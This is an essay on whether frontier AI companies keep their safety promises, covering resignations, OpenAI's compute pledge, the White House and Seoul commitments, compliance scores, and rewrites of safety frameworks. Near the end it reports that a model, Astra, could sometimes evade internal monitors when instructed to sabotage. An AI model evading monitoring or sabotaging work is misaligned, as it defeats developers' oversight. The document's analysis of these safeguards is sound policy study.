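Even an informative record reflects the conduct of particular people, who may leave. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October after three and a half years there. He described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), although OpenAI is almost eleven years old. The company's growth explains much of this, but most of the staff who would have to keep its early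 promises cannot have been there when it made them.

Kreps argued in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990) that a company's name can keep its promises credible after its founders leave, because each generation of owners can sell a good name to the next. But Steven Tadelis argued in *What's in a Name?* (1999) that bad owners will also buy good names when customers cannot see that a business has changed hands. Rivals would notice if a frontier AI developer got a new owner or chief executive, but they might miss a change in who decides whether a model is ready for release.

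Suppose A is 90% confident in B's present leaders and would be 50% confident in unknown successors. If the leaders have a 50% chance of being replaced before the decisive release, A's confidence should be 70%, just below the 71% threshold in the original stag hunt.

New investors can change a company's conduct even if its leaders stay. Connor Martin says in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that OpenAI and Anthropic may sincerely want to slow down, but the stock market gives them a strong incentive not to. AI shares fell in the week after the two companies' leaders called for a slowdown. Anthropic went public two months later, so its earlier record dates from before its leaders had to consider a share price.

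### Staff as judges of reputation

Employees see much that rivals cannot, and they can leave. If researchers prefer careful employers, a careless company will lose some of them and so gain less from rushing, much as if it had been fined. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on this. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

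Amodei gives no figures or named example to support this claim, and competitors don't always copy one another's precautions. Constantin reports Amodei saying that rivals sometimes cite Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a reason for customers to choose them instead. Customers then push the industry toward weaker safeguards, the opposite of recruits' influence.

Recruits can also reward only what they can see. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract employees and investors while weakening its safety pledges. Amodei maintains that the company's record supports its strategy, but he concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field. A company following this strategy has the same reason to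 stay ahead as a careless one, so a rival cannot tell them apart by their speed.

### What the departures of 2026 show

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining. He announced his resignation on September 8 with the words "Neither company is acting responsibly." He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but doesn't show that he was right.

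Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried about the future, because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His resignation therefore reflects an insider's forecast that a tolerable record will not last, based on four months in one part of the company. He also said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. If he is right, Anthropic could rush out of fear, as a well-intentioned company might in a stag hunt.

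Neither company immediately responded to a request for comment from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic later said its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry and pointed to its testing and safety policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. M24Digital's *Anthropic respondió a las alarmas de Jacob Coxon* (2026) ("Anthropic Responded to Jacob Coxon's Warnings") noted that the company also called for a lawful, verifiable way for companies to coordinate the pace of releases, but did not answer Coxon point by point.

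Some of Coxon's colleagues were more direct. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger. He said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Their candor suggests that Anthropic's staff can criticize the company publicly without having to leave, though it doesn't show that the company will act on their concerns.

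Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, releasing systems and fixing the problems that appeared. Bot Mutiny quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. This is a separate reason to doubt that a good record will last. A company could keep the same intentions and procedures and still become more dangerous, because each mistake does more harm.

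Robinson had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and wanted the rigor of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson also told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken". That is harder for an outsider to check than a claim about a particular launch.

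A single public resignation over safety should barely change a rival's estimate of whether a company is careful. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 resigns this way each year at a careful company and three in 1,000 at a careless one. With 3,000 employees, the careful company has a 95% chance of at least one such resignation in a year, and the careless company is almost certain to have one. If a rival thought a company was equally likely to be careful or careless, learning that it had at least one such resignation should lower the rival's estimate that it is careful only from 50% to 49%. The rival would learn more from the number of resignations, since it should expect about three a year from a careful company and nine from a careless one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four similar warnings since 2023 from people more senior than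 Coxon.

Even these counts can mislead. A company whose employees rarely think about disaster will have few resignations over it, however careless the company is. Coxon said OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Employees who are worried may also stay for their shares, or because they think they can do more good inside the company. Some departures are about the whole industry. When Benton left Anthropic to join METR, he blamed competition, which he said pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

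### Bengio's call to leave

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded researchers to quit the frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to do good. But he argues that their work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects each American company's belief that it must come first because only it would use the technology morally. He also invites people to join groups such as LawZero, his own nonprofit, which develops safer AI.

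His appeal conflicts with Amodei's strategy. A race to the top needs researchers to leave careless companies for careful ones. If they leave all frontier companies equally, a company loses the same amount whether or not it is careful, so its trust threshold does not change. The departures could still slow every company down if enough researchers left and the companies could not easily replace them.

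Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 researchers would object to a rushed release, and that 30 of those 40 leave. Objectors would then make up only 14% of the remaining researchers. The company's past record would be the same, but rivals would have less reason to expect similar conduct in the future.

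## What counts as a broken safety promise, and the record since 2023

Employees who object to a rushed release have a stronger case if their company clearly promised not to rush. Rivals need the same clarity to judge whether the company kept its promise. The argument that developers can earn trust by their conduct therefore has a third premise, that their promises are definite enough for others to tell when one is broken. Developers have made enough public promises since 2023 to test this premise.

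### Four ways to depart from a promise

Suppose that a developer promises to publish a safety report with every new model. It can depart from this promise in four ways:

- A breach is a failure to do what the company promised. It releases a model and never publishes a report.
- Late performance means doing what it promised, but after the time for it has passed. It publishes the report three weeks after the release.
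- A narrow reinterpretation means claiming to have kept the promise by reading it to require less than people had understood. It calls the release a "preview" and says it promised reports only for finished products.
- An openly announced revision means changing the promise in public before it falls due. It announces that from next year it will publish reports only for its most capable models, and explains why.

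A late report can still inform customers, but it is no use to anyone who wanted to object before the release. A company that openly revises a promise is being honest, but it can hurt a rival that relied on the original. If company B slowed down because company A promised to be careful, and B needs six months to speed up again, a month's notice from A leaves B at a disadvantage for five months.

Narrow reinterpretations are the hardest to judge, because the company and its critics disagree about what it promised. The philosopher William Paley argued in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785) that people are bound by what they believed the other side understood when they made the promise. His example was a conqueror who promised a garrison that no blood would be shed if it surrendered, then buried the soldiers alive. Paley's rule suits AI companies fairly well, since they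 choose their own words and can see from the press how people have taken them. Courts often apply a related rule to contracts, reading an unclear term against the party that wrote it. But courts rarely get to interpret voluntary commitments, so a company can insist on its own reading indefinitely.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. They wrote that OpenAI would spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem, spread over four years. (Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialized chips.)

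The team lasted less than a year, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 after both leaders resigned. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources thought the problem got worse after the board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, while one thought it had existed from the start. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

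OpenAI did not comment for Kahn's article. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike for his work and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. That summer, five senators asked in *Letter to OpenAI* (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024) whether the company would honor its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported OpenAI's answer that it was upholding the promise. OpenAI added that it had always intended the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman made the same point in a post that appears in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*.

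The original announcement supports part of this reply. Leike and Sutskever wrote that they expected "many teams to contribute", so OpenAI never promised to give all the compute to the Superalignment team. But it did promise the compute for aligning superintelligence, which it described as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI counts all its safety work toward the 20%, that would be a narrow reinterpretation of the promise, because the announcement treated work on current models as separate.

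Whether OpenAI also committed a breach depends on a schedule it never published. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, then by the time it disbanded the team ten months later, it would have owed about 17 units on the first schedule, 4 on the second and perhaps 1 on the third. If it had provided 1 or 2 units, it would have been far behind on the first schedule, somewhat behind on the second and up to date on the third. The pledge's literal wording gives OpenAI until July 2027 to finish.

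The promised compute also becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grows, because the promise covers a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI now has twenty times as much compute, the promised amount is only 1% of what it has. Altman's post referred to "at least 20% of the computing resources" but left out the July 2023 cutoff, so a reader could easily take it for a much larger promise than the original.

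Several people have described how the team was treated, and their accounts largely agree. OpenAI probably knew that its readers expected the new team to be well supplied, so it did badly by Paley's rule. But a rival could not have proved a breach in 2024, and still cannot without seeing how OpenAI has used its chips.

### The White House commitments

The Biden administration obtained broader promises in the same month as OpenAI's pledge, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

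The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They promised to protect the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models from theft, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help users identify AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

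It would be hard to show that a company had broken some of these promises. For example, it is unclear how much a company must do to keep its promise of "empowering trust and safety teams". The promise to publish reports is more specific. It covers "all new significant model public releases within scope", and the reports should include the results of safety tests. But it has no deadline, and promises that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful than "the current industry frontier". A company whose new model trails the best one on the market could therefore argue that it owes no report. The September version instead used each company's own best model as the standard.

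It is also unclear when the promises end. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. California's SB 53 now covers some of the same issues, but the White House document leaves open whether a state law would count.

### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". That summit opened on February 10, 2025.

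The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on dangerous AI. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Mistral did not. Their failure to publish a framework sixteen months after the deadline is as clear a breach as any in the record. DeepSeek and Alibaba had no framework either, but they were not among the original 16 signatories.

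Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline only nominally. On February 10 it published a draft that applied to unspecified future models and promised a revised version within three months, but it didn't publish the finished framework until August. xAI was therefore late in keeping both the promise made in Seoul and its own promise to revise the draft.

More importantly, each signatory promised to define in its framework the thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable. The signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But each company sets its own thresholds, and a company that sets them high enough, or describes them vaguely enough, will never have to stop development or deployment.

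The Seoul text also allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they explain the changes publicly. According to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers accused the companies of "moving the goalposts". A company that announced such a change openly revised its own policy rather than breaching it. But some of the new policies depend on what competitors do, and the Seoul promise to stop had no exception for a company whose rivals carried on.

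### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model. It did not publish a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's limits and safety tests. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant public releases, and had promised in Seoul to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments.

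Tulsee Doshi, a Google product leader, told TechCrunch in early April that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when it made the model generally available. Google published a short card on April 16, 22 days after the release, and added a fuller account of its tests for dangerous capabilities on April 28. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute.

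Google published its card 22 days late if an experimental release counts as a release, but early if only general availability counts, because the model did not reach that stage until June. Google's reading, that only general availability counts, was narrow. The White House text refers to "public releases" without excepting experimental ones, and Google had opened the model to users of its free app within a week. But neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a date for such reports, so the charge of lateness depends on the reasonable assumption that a safety report should come out with the model it describes.

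OpenAI behaved similarly that year. It released its research agent, Deep Research, on February 2 but did not publish the accompanying safety report until February 25. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. As with Google, whether a report was due depended largely on how the company classified its own product.

The lack of a deadline had already caused trouble with a pledge on outside testing. At the UK's Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the UK institute access. When Computer Weekly asked the British government about the delay, the government replied that the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

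### Scoring companies against the White House list

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, measured compliance more systematically. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in what the 16 signatories had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

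The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. Average scores varied more between promises than between companies. The last column of the table uses the scores of the four signatories that are also frontier developers.

| Promise | Average of all 16 companies | Average of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
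|---|---|---|
| Identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | 82% |
| Study risks to society | 55% | 75% |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 88% |
| Red-team models | 35% | 83% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | 42% |

Protecting model weights is the weakest area in both columns. The average for all 16 companies depends on which score is used for the data company Palantir, which Wang and colleagues score at 0% in one part of their paper and 100% in another. The highest average, for identifying AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

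Every company had reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step when a promise was vague. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

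The scores do not show that the promises changed the companies' behavior. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's business practices fit the commitments better. If so, the White House mostly asked the leading companies to promise what they were already doing, and a rival learns little from seeing them keep those promises.

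A bigger limitation is that the scores measure disclosure. Suppose one company follows nine of ten good practices but publishes evidence of only five, while another follows six and publishes evidence of all six. The first company would score 50% and the second 60%. This matters most for the security of model weights, where a company may have good reason to keep its protections secret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think most companies could safely reveal more than they do. They praise Anthropic for a public page that lists each of its commitments next to what the company has done about it.

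The scores also leave out promises that were not on the White House list. OpenAI ranked first on evidence gathered through the end of 2024, the year it disbanded the Superalignment team, and the dispute over its 20% compute pledge did not lower its score.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers a wider range of conduct. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to June 3. The top score is 4.3, equivalent to an A+. The table shows the overall scores and the grades in two of the areas. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

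| Company | Overall score | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | No |
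| Mistral | 0.33 | D- | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, so this doesn't prove the index is unfair, but answering helps a company's score because it gives the reviewers more evidence and is itself one of the indicators. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey, although the reviewers also criticized its weak testing and Grok's production of sexual images of minors. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by the institute itself, against building superintelligence. A company could reasonably decline to sign it without breaking any promise.

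The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth. It also says it is hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little.

A high grade also doesn't mean that a company has kept its word, because a company can weaken a strict promise and still outscore competitors that promised little to begin with. Anthropic's safety framework received the best grade, a B-, because the reviewers found it the most detailed. But one of them wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its earlier pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

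### Differences between companies and between promises

Leading developers' scores vary more by type of promise than by company. On the White House list, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI score between 67% and 83% overall, but the four companies' average ranges from 42% to 100% across the eight promises. In the AI Safety Index, the top three companies' overall scores are within 0.65 points of one another, but their grades, converted to points, average about 2.9 for information sharing and 1.2 for existential safety.

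Differences between companies are much clearer across the whole industry. Mistral and Z.ai missed a deadline that their larger competitors met, and the wording of the promise does not excuse them. But a developer deciding whether to slow down worries mostly about the companies closest to the frontier, and these records are least useful for telling those companies apart.

The leading companies have most reliably kept promises to publish something, especially something that also helps sell the product. The serious disputes are about promises to give up scarce computing power or stop work on a model, which would reduce a company's lead if it kept them. OpenAI earned many of the points in its 83% score for things that a company racing its rivals would also have done, so the score doesn't estimate the chance that OpenAI will be careful when its rivals are.

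Companies have good reason to leave room to revise technical standards. A danger threshold that seemed sensible in 2023 could be meaningless for the models of 2026, and a company that stuck to it might be less safe as a result. But this does not explain why the Superalignment pledge was vague. OpenAI knew how much compute it had secured in July 2023. It could have promised a fixed number of chip-hours each year, defined which research would count, and asked an outside accountant to publish the total. Its competitors would have known by the summer of 2024 whether it was keeping its promise.

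## Safety policies that companies can rewrite

Even a promise that exact would give rivals little assurance if OpenAI could change it once it became hard to keep. Companies can change their safety frameworks, which contain their most important promises about when they would stop work on a dangerous model. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have since rewritten theirs, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had reached one of their own danger thresholds.

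### If-then commitments

A framework consists largely of if-then commitments. If a model shows a certain dangerous capability, the company must have a certain safeguard in place before it takes the next step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a person with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. Other commitments restrict further training or internal use.

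These promises are easier to make than a promise to slow down now, because the company gives up nothing until the danger appears. A developer that expects dangerous models next year can make the same promise as one that never expects them. These promises are also more definite than a promise to be careful. But the company that makes the promise also runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

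### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic modeled its 2023 policy on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) specified safeguards for models of a given degree of danger. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

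Some of the early rules worked badly. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it finished one round of tests three days after the policy's three-month limit. The policy also called for a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, which Anthropic's methods could not reliably measure. Version 2.0 extended the limit to six months. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards because, according to the changelog, Anthropic had decided that the level it first chose was not dangerous enough. These reasons are plausible, and Anthropic disclosed its own shortfalls, but both changes made the policy easier to keep.

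In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs, and split its threshold for AI research into one for automating entry-level research and one for a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. On May 14 it changed a footnote about which thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and the old wording may have promised too much, since stopping a skilled employee who already has access is very hard. But Anthropic narrowed the promise only eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

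Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, went much further. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The research organization GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. One of those safeguards, RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard of protection against state hackers, became an industry-wide recommendation. GovAI says Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. The company also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, though it calls these goals "not hard commitments".

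### The argument over the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic justifies the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would lead the field and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reports that the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns.

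Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that."

Replying to Karnofsky's post on LessWrong, a commenter wrote that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy to them as conditional on what competitors did. The employees had talked about revising it as they learned more, which the commenter considered "drastically different". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic abandoned commitments including a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when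 it made them.

Anthropic made this revision openly, before the situation it feared had arisen. But the company fares poorly under Paley's rule that a promise means what the promiser believed others understood by it. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, so the drawbacks Karnofsky sees in one company pausing alone would have been much the same then. If those drawbacks justify abandoning the promise, a rival should never have relied on it.

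### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Under its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI planned to rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after adding safeguards. It would release only models rated medium or below, and continue developing only those rated high or below. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings and began judging safeguards separately from capabilities. It also removed persuasion from the framework, leaving three main areas of risk: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

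A model at the High threshold now needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. The framework describes detailed safeguards only for the High threshold. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

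Companies can set very different thresholds for the same danger. One of OpenAI's Critical thresholds for self-improvement is a generational advance in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal rate of progress. A company whose rate of progress had tripled would have passed Anthropic's threshold but not this OpenAI threshold, so a rival cannot compare the two companies by whether each has crossed its own threshold.

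The companies also differ in who can change the rules. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leaders reviews each proposed change and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, but the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, which need the board's approval. Before approving them, the board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with power to choose directors.

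### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the 2024 version of its framework, the company said it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as more precise testing, if a model approached one of these levels before safeguards were ready. The option of taking other steps gave it more discretion than a promise to stop would have.

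The February 2025 version presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Google DeepMind said these would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did. Anthropic gave much the same argument for its rewrite a year later. In September 2025 Google DeepMind tightened other parts of the framework, adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extending its safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

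### Clauses tied to rivals

All three companies therefore let competitors' conduct affect their own precautions, but they do so in different ways.

| Company | Effect of rivals' conduct | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may loosen safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones | It must confirm this rigorously, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
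| Google DeepMind | It may not adopt some safeguards if other developers do not | No specific test |
| Anthropic | It must delay if necessary to match competitors that contain catastrophic risk | It must have strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can do so |
| Anthropic | It must delay if necessary to contain catastrophic risk while it has a significant lead | It must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model |

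OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's have opposite effects when nobody can tell how careful a rival is. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards, because it may loosen them only after confirming that the rival is careless. Anthropic may go ahead unless it has strong evidence that its competitors are careful. Such evidence is scarce, so Anthropic's clause will seldom require it to delay. If two companies both adopted that clause, each could wait for the other to prove that it is careful, as in a stag hunt.

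Clauses like OpenAI's can lead all companies to loosen their safeguards together. Suppose we score safeguards from 0 to 100. Companies A, B and C are at 80 when company D releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 40. A, B and C could each drop to 41 and still be more protective than D. The industry's average would fall from 70 to about 41, even though only D had done anything its rivals considered careless.

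OpenAI's condition about overall risk offers some protection, but each company may apply it only to the risk that it adds itself. If D's release has already raised the chance of a disaster to 10%, and three more companies follow, each adding two percentage points, each might decide that its own contribution is not meaningful, even though together they would raise the chance to 16%.

Such clauses can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor has adopted, if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, but it does not promise to delay a model to do so. If its argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other companies are creating anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report, which makes the argument harder to use casually.

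### OpenAI reaches its cyber threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI tightened its security requirements and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, but let other work continue.

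Whether this met the framework's requirement to halt depends on when the requirement took effect. If it took effect once OpenAI could no longer rule out the danger, all development of Astra should have stopped until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could reply that its new security requirements specified those safeguards. If the requirement took effect only when OpenAI formally classified the model, there was nothing left to halt, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, declared both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

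OpenAI did give up some speed. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. But the two-week pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved, so OpenAI might have paused even without a threshold. It restarted the large run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning.

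The company also had to judge safeguards it knew were imperfect. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a difficult set of cyber tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and OpenAI initially restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage. It also reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions. Releasing the model may have been reasonable, but the framework gives a rival no definite standard for checking that judgment.

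OpenAI had not replaced the framework by then. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting it, and OpenAI's September 1 announcement still linked to the version introduced in April 2025. On September 28, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. The company had expected, but not promised, to update the rules before reaching Critical. Because it had not done so, it decided what a Critical model needed when it already had one that it wanted to sell.

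### Anthropic reaches its research threshold

Anthropic reached its own threshold that November. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, applies when the company observes or expects AI to double the rate of progress. Anthropic defines this as two years' normal progress in one year. If more computing power and better methods normally increase effective scale ninefold in a year, they would increase it 81-fold at the doubled rate. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the acceleration.

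Anthropic had warned in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it filed an amendment saying that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the amendment is about the company's expected progress and the documentation is about a single model.

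Declaring the threshold early counts in Anthropic's favor, since it could have waited for firmer evidence. But the declaration did not oblige it to slow down. The policy says that at this threshold Anthropic will do the following:

- Complete ambitious research projects on security
- Record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for problems
- Test its models for harmful tendencies and its safeguards for weaknesses
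- Publish its progress in risk reports, with outside review

Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April, and METR had begun publishing reviews of Anthropic's risk claims.

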